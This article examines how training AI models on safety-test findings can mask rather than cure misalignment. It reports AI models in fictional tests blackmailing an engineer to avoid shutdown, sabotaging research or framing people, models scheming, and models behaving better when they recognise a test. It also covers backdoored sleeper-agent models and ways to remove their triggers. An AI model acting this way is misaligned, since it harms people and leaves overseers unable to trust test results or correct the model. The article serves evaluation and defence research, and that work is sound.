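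*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran into this problem. In tests that used fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The team built its experiments around three of these tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average.

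Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced the failure rate only to 15%. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them.

The team then improved the answers. While generating them, it added instructions to the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and it removed those instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts made the same choices but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these worked much better:

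| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary answers | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

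Training on similar dilemmas nearly eliminated misaligned behaviour in these three tests. It did not reduce misaligned behaviour in automated audits that the team had kept out of training, which look for many kinds of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

The dataset in the last row is quite unlike the tests, in which the AI faces a dilemma and can act on it with software tools. Here a person faces the dilemma and the AI only advises them. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. The model trained on this data matched the best result from training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, using about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, and it did better on an older version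 of the wider automated assessment.

The quality of the answers also mattered. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. When this step was skipped, the model made harmful choices 19% of the time. Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

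The advice data depended partly on the test. The team compared many datasets on the same three tests, and the program that wrote the questions started from a summary of the behaviour the team wanted to prevent. Some of the match at 1% may therefore come from choosing the dataset that happened to score best. The wider assessment is better evidence that the training generalised.

Released models also provide some evidence. Of these, Anthropic trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the dilemmas similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4 because those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways.

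### Repairing the cause

Kutasov and colleagues think the failure came from a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat conversations without tools, so in the test dilemmas the model relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in one scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

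If the explanation is right, changing the model's predictions about how an AI behaves should help even without dilemmas in the training data. The team started with a base model, which had been trained only on general text. They trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on ordinary chats. With enough documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to existing safety exercises also gave a small improvement, although the model never needed the tools.

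In these experiments, the failure is a harmful decision in an invented situation rather than a wrong label on a slightly perturbed input. The findings may still apply to jailbreaks and prompt injections, because there too the developer trains on a sample of failures and hopes that this fixes the rest. The text-scoring models of Tamber and colleagues fit the pattern, since training on one kind of attack left them vulnerable to another. But nobody has repeated the comparison with jailbreaks, so how far the findings apply is unknown.

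Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on exactly the inputs the developer cares about when the problem is narrow, such as one specific jailbreak. They avoided this for the dilemmas because they saw blackmail as a symptom of a much broader failure. A developer often can't tell in advance which kind of problem a test has found. Even a narrow repair needs to be checked with fresh examples. When Yang and colleagues trained a model against one injected instruction, half of their new attacks with that same instruction still worked.

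### When a few dozen examples reach training

A small leak from testing into training may do no harm. Anthropic (2025) describes one in an appendix to its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The company mostly used early alignment results to make broad decisions about how much safety training to run and how strongly to emphasise the model's response to system prompts. As an experiment, it also used its automated auditing tool to make a few dozen reinforcement learning prompts.

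Anthropic saw no appreciable change in the model's behaviour, even in the narrow areas the prompts targeted. It was confident that the audits remained valid, partly because the tool writes new scenarios each time and often tries several ways of provoking a behaviour. The company also added dozens of new evaluations after making the training prompts.

That result is reassuring about the test, but it also means that the prompts fixed none of the model's faults. The appendix gives no figures, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. It also doesn't show how many examples would make the audits unreliable. The 10,000 transcripts in the later Sonnet 4 experiments did change the score, but those experiments used a different model and training method.

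### Can training teach a model to hide a behaviour?

Adversarial training that only partly repairs a model can make the remaining fault harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, including one that behaved harmfully only when a trigger in the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that such behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers.

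Suppose, for example, that a backdoor's trigger is one exact phrase, but the model also misbehaves on 30 of the 100 similar phrases that a tester tries. The developer then trains the model to behave well on those 30. The model may learn to misbehave only on the exact phrase, which the tester never tried. The measured failure rate would then fall from 30% to zero even though the backdoor still works.

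The main objection is that Hubinger and colleagues trained the deceptive behaviour into their models themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that their work does not show models becoming deceptive on their own. It shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not how often the behaviour arises in the first place.

Later work has had more success at removing planted backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. They fine-tuned each one to prefer harmless answers, with and without attacks on its hidden activations, and never used the keyword in training. A separate reward model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for three of the five:

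| | Keyword present: original model | Keyword present: ordinary fine-tuning | Keyword present: with latent attacks | No keyword: with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| Model B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| Model C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped Model B but did little for Model C. Training with the latent attacks helped all three models much more and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point. But each repaired model scored lower with its keyword than without it, and for Model C the gap was almost four points, so some of the planted behaviour may remain. The attacks also aimed at harmful answers in general, so a developer using this method would need a rough idea of the hidden behaviour, though not of its trigger.

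*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a different repair, which plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger to displace the unknown one. Across 115 experiments, this step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Making the model unlearn the harmless backdoor then removed almost all the original ones that remained. When a model contained several original backdoors (up to four), the first step erased only about 36% of them.

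In both projects, the researchers knew the original trigger and could use it to check the repair. A developer who suspects a hidden behaviour but doesn't know its trigger can't do this and has to rely on tests that may never include it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently under test even without a planted trigger. If it can tell tests from real use, it can do well on them by behaving better whenever it notices one. Training on test-like scenarios could strengthen this habit, because the training rewards good behaviour only in those scenarios.

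Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models which were which. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers.

The team summarised each model's results as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

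These figures measure what a model can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly, which they did not test. They could only partly correct for the effect of which model wrote a transcript. All the models they compared for this effect judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use, and the effect explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Some of the apparent skill may therefore be a reaction to another model's style.

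Other evidence comes from what models write while they work. Li and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. The rise could be a side effect of training on dilemmas like those in the test, but such training can't be the only cause of such high rates. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a similar level with a different training procedure, and Anthropic had not trained it on those dilemmas.

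When a model recognises a test, the result is misleading only if that recognition changes the model's behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic checked for this by suppressing the patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that represented a situation as artificial. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misaligned behaviour then increased in some cases, but the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Recognising the tests therefore explains part of Sonnet 4.5's good score, though some of its improvement over earlier models was probably real.

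OpenAI's reasoning models raise the same difficulty. According to another talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, training reduced scheming in o3 and o4-mini by a factor of about 30, where scheming means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. The models' awareness of their situation increased during the same training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that covert behaviour became more common when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. Some of the reduction may therefore disappear outside a test, but these results don't show how much.

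### Separate attacks for training and measurement

The simplest protection is to keep some attacks out of training and test on those, but the choice of attacks matters. Suppose a developer has 1,000 jailbreaks of ten kinds. A random split puts all ten kinds in both the training and test sets, so the test set mostly contains variations on attacks the model was trained on. Keeping three whole kinds out of training makes the test harder.

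A developer who compares many training methods needs a third set of tests, used neither for training nor for choosing between methods. *Teaching Claude Why* used the three dilemma tests to choose between datasets and the wider audits to check the outcome. Using the audits to choose as well would have left no untouched measure.

Holding some attacks back for testing leaves the model somewhat less robust, because it doesn't train on them. Splitting the attacks also makes each measurement less precise, because there are fewer to test with. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success.

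The choice is harder when the measurement set exposes a serious weakness. If the model is about to be released, leaving the weakness unrepaired just to keep the test out of training would be difficult to defend. The developer can train on the finding and write new attacks to replace the ones used, or look for a repair that doesn't involve training on the original attacks, as Anthropic did with the advice data.

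### New tests and outside testers

Generating new tests for every round avoids using up a fixed set, but it makes scores harder to compare. If the attack success rate falls from 20% to 10% between two checkpoints, the second set of attacks may have been weaker. To check, the developer can run the new attacks on the old checkpoint too, which doubles the number of runs. New attacks from the same program may also share a style that a model trained on earlier ones could recognise.

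Tests that look more like real use could help with that. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that existing test suites may not cover all the uses in which a new model could misbehave, and proposes testing the model before release by simulating how people will use it afterwards. OpenAI still considers traditional stress tests crucial, because a simulation of ordinary use will seldom include rare situations. Adversarial attacks are usually among these rare situations.

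Outside testers can keep their attacks from the model's developer and may make different mistakes than the developer does. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* points out that the models that graded Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes testing by two outside groups, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

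The developer has to give outside testers access early enough for their findings to matter, and has less detail to work with if the testers keep their attacks secret. If the testers hand over full transcripts and the developer trains on them, the outside test has the same problem as an internal one. A model can also recognise an outside test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

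### A record of what reached training

None of these measures helps an outside reader who doesn't know which findings the developer trained on. A useful record would list each finding, the date, what the training team received and which tests it had not seen. How much a later score means depends on those details:

| What the training team used | What a better score on the old test supports |
|---|---|
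| Nothing from the test | The model has improved on this kind of input |
| Only a general finding, such as "obeys harmful system prompts" | Probably the same, though the team may have tuned training to the test |
| New examples of the same kind | Training worked for that kind of input, and perhaps no further |
| The test prompts themselves | The model handles those prompts |

Anthropic has published parts of such a record. It named the two released models that it trained on dilemmas like those in its test, and it disclosed the few dozen prompts made with its audit tool. Li and colleagues also recommend publishing each safety result with the rate at which models recognise the test as a test.

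Keeping a record of how test findings are used in training takes little computation, but a detailed one could give attackers ideas, so a developer might show the full version only to outside evaluators. The record will also miss some of the ways a test influences training. For example, a researcher who has read the test results may choose different training data because of them without copying any prompts, and the record is unlikely to show this.
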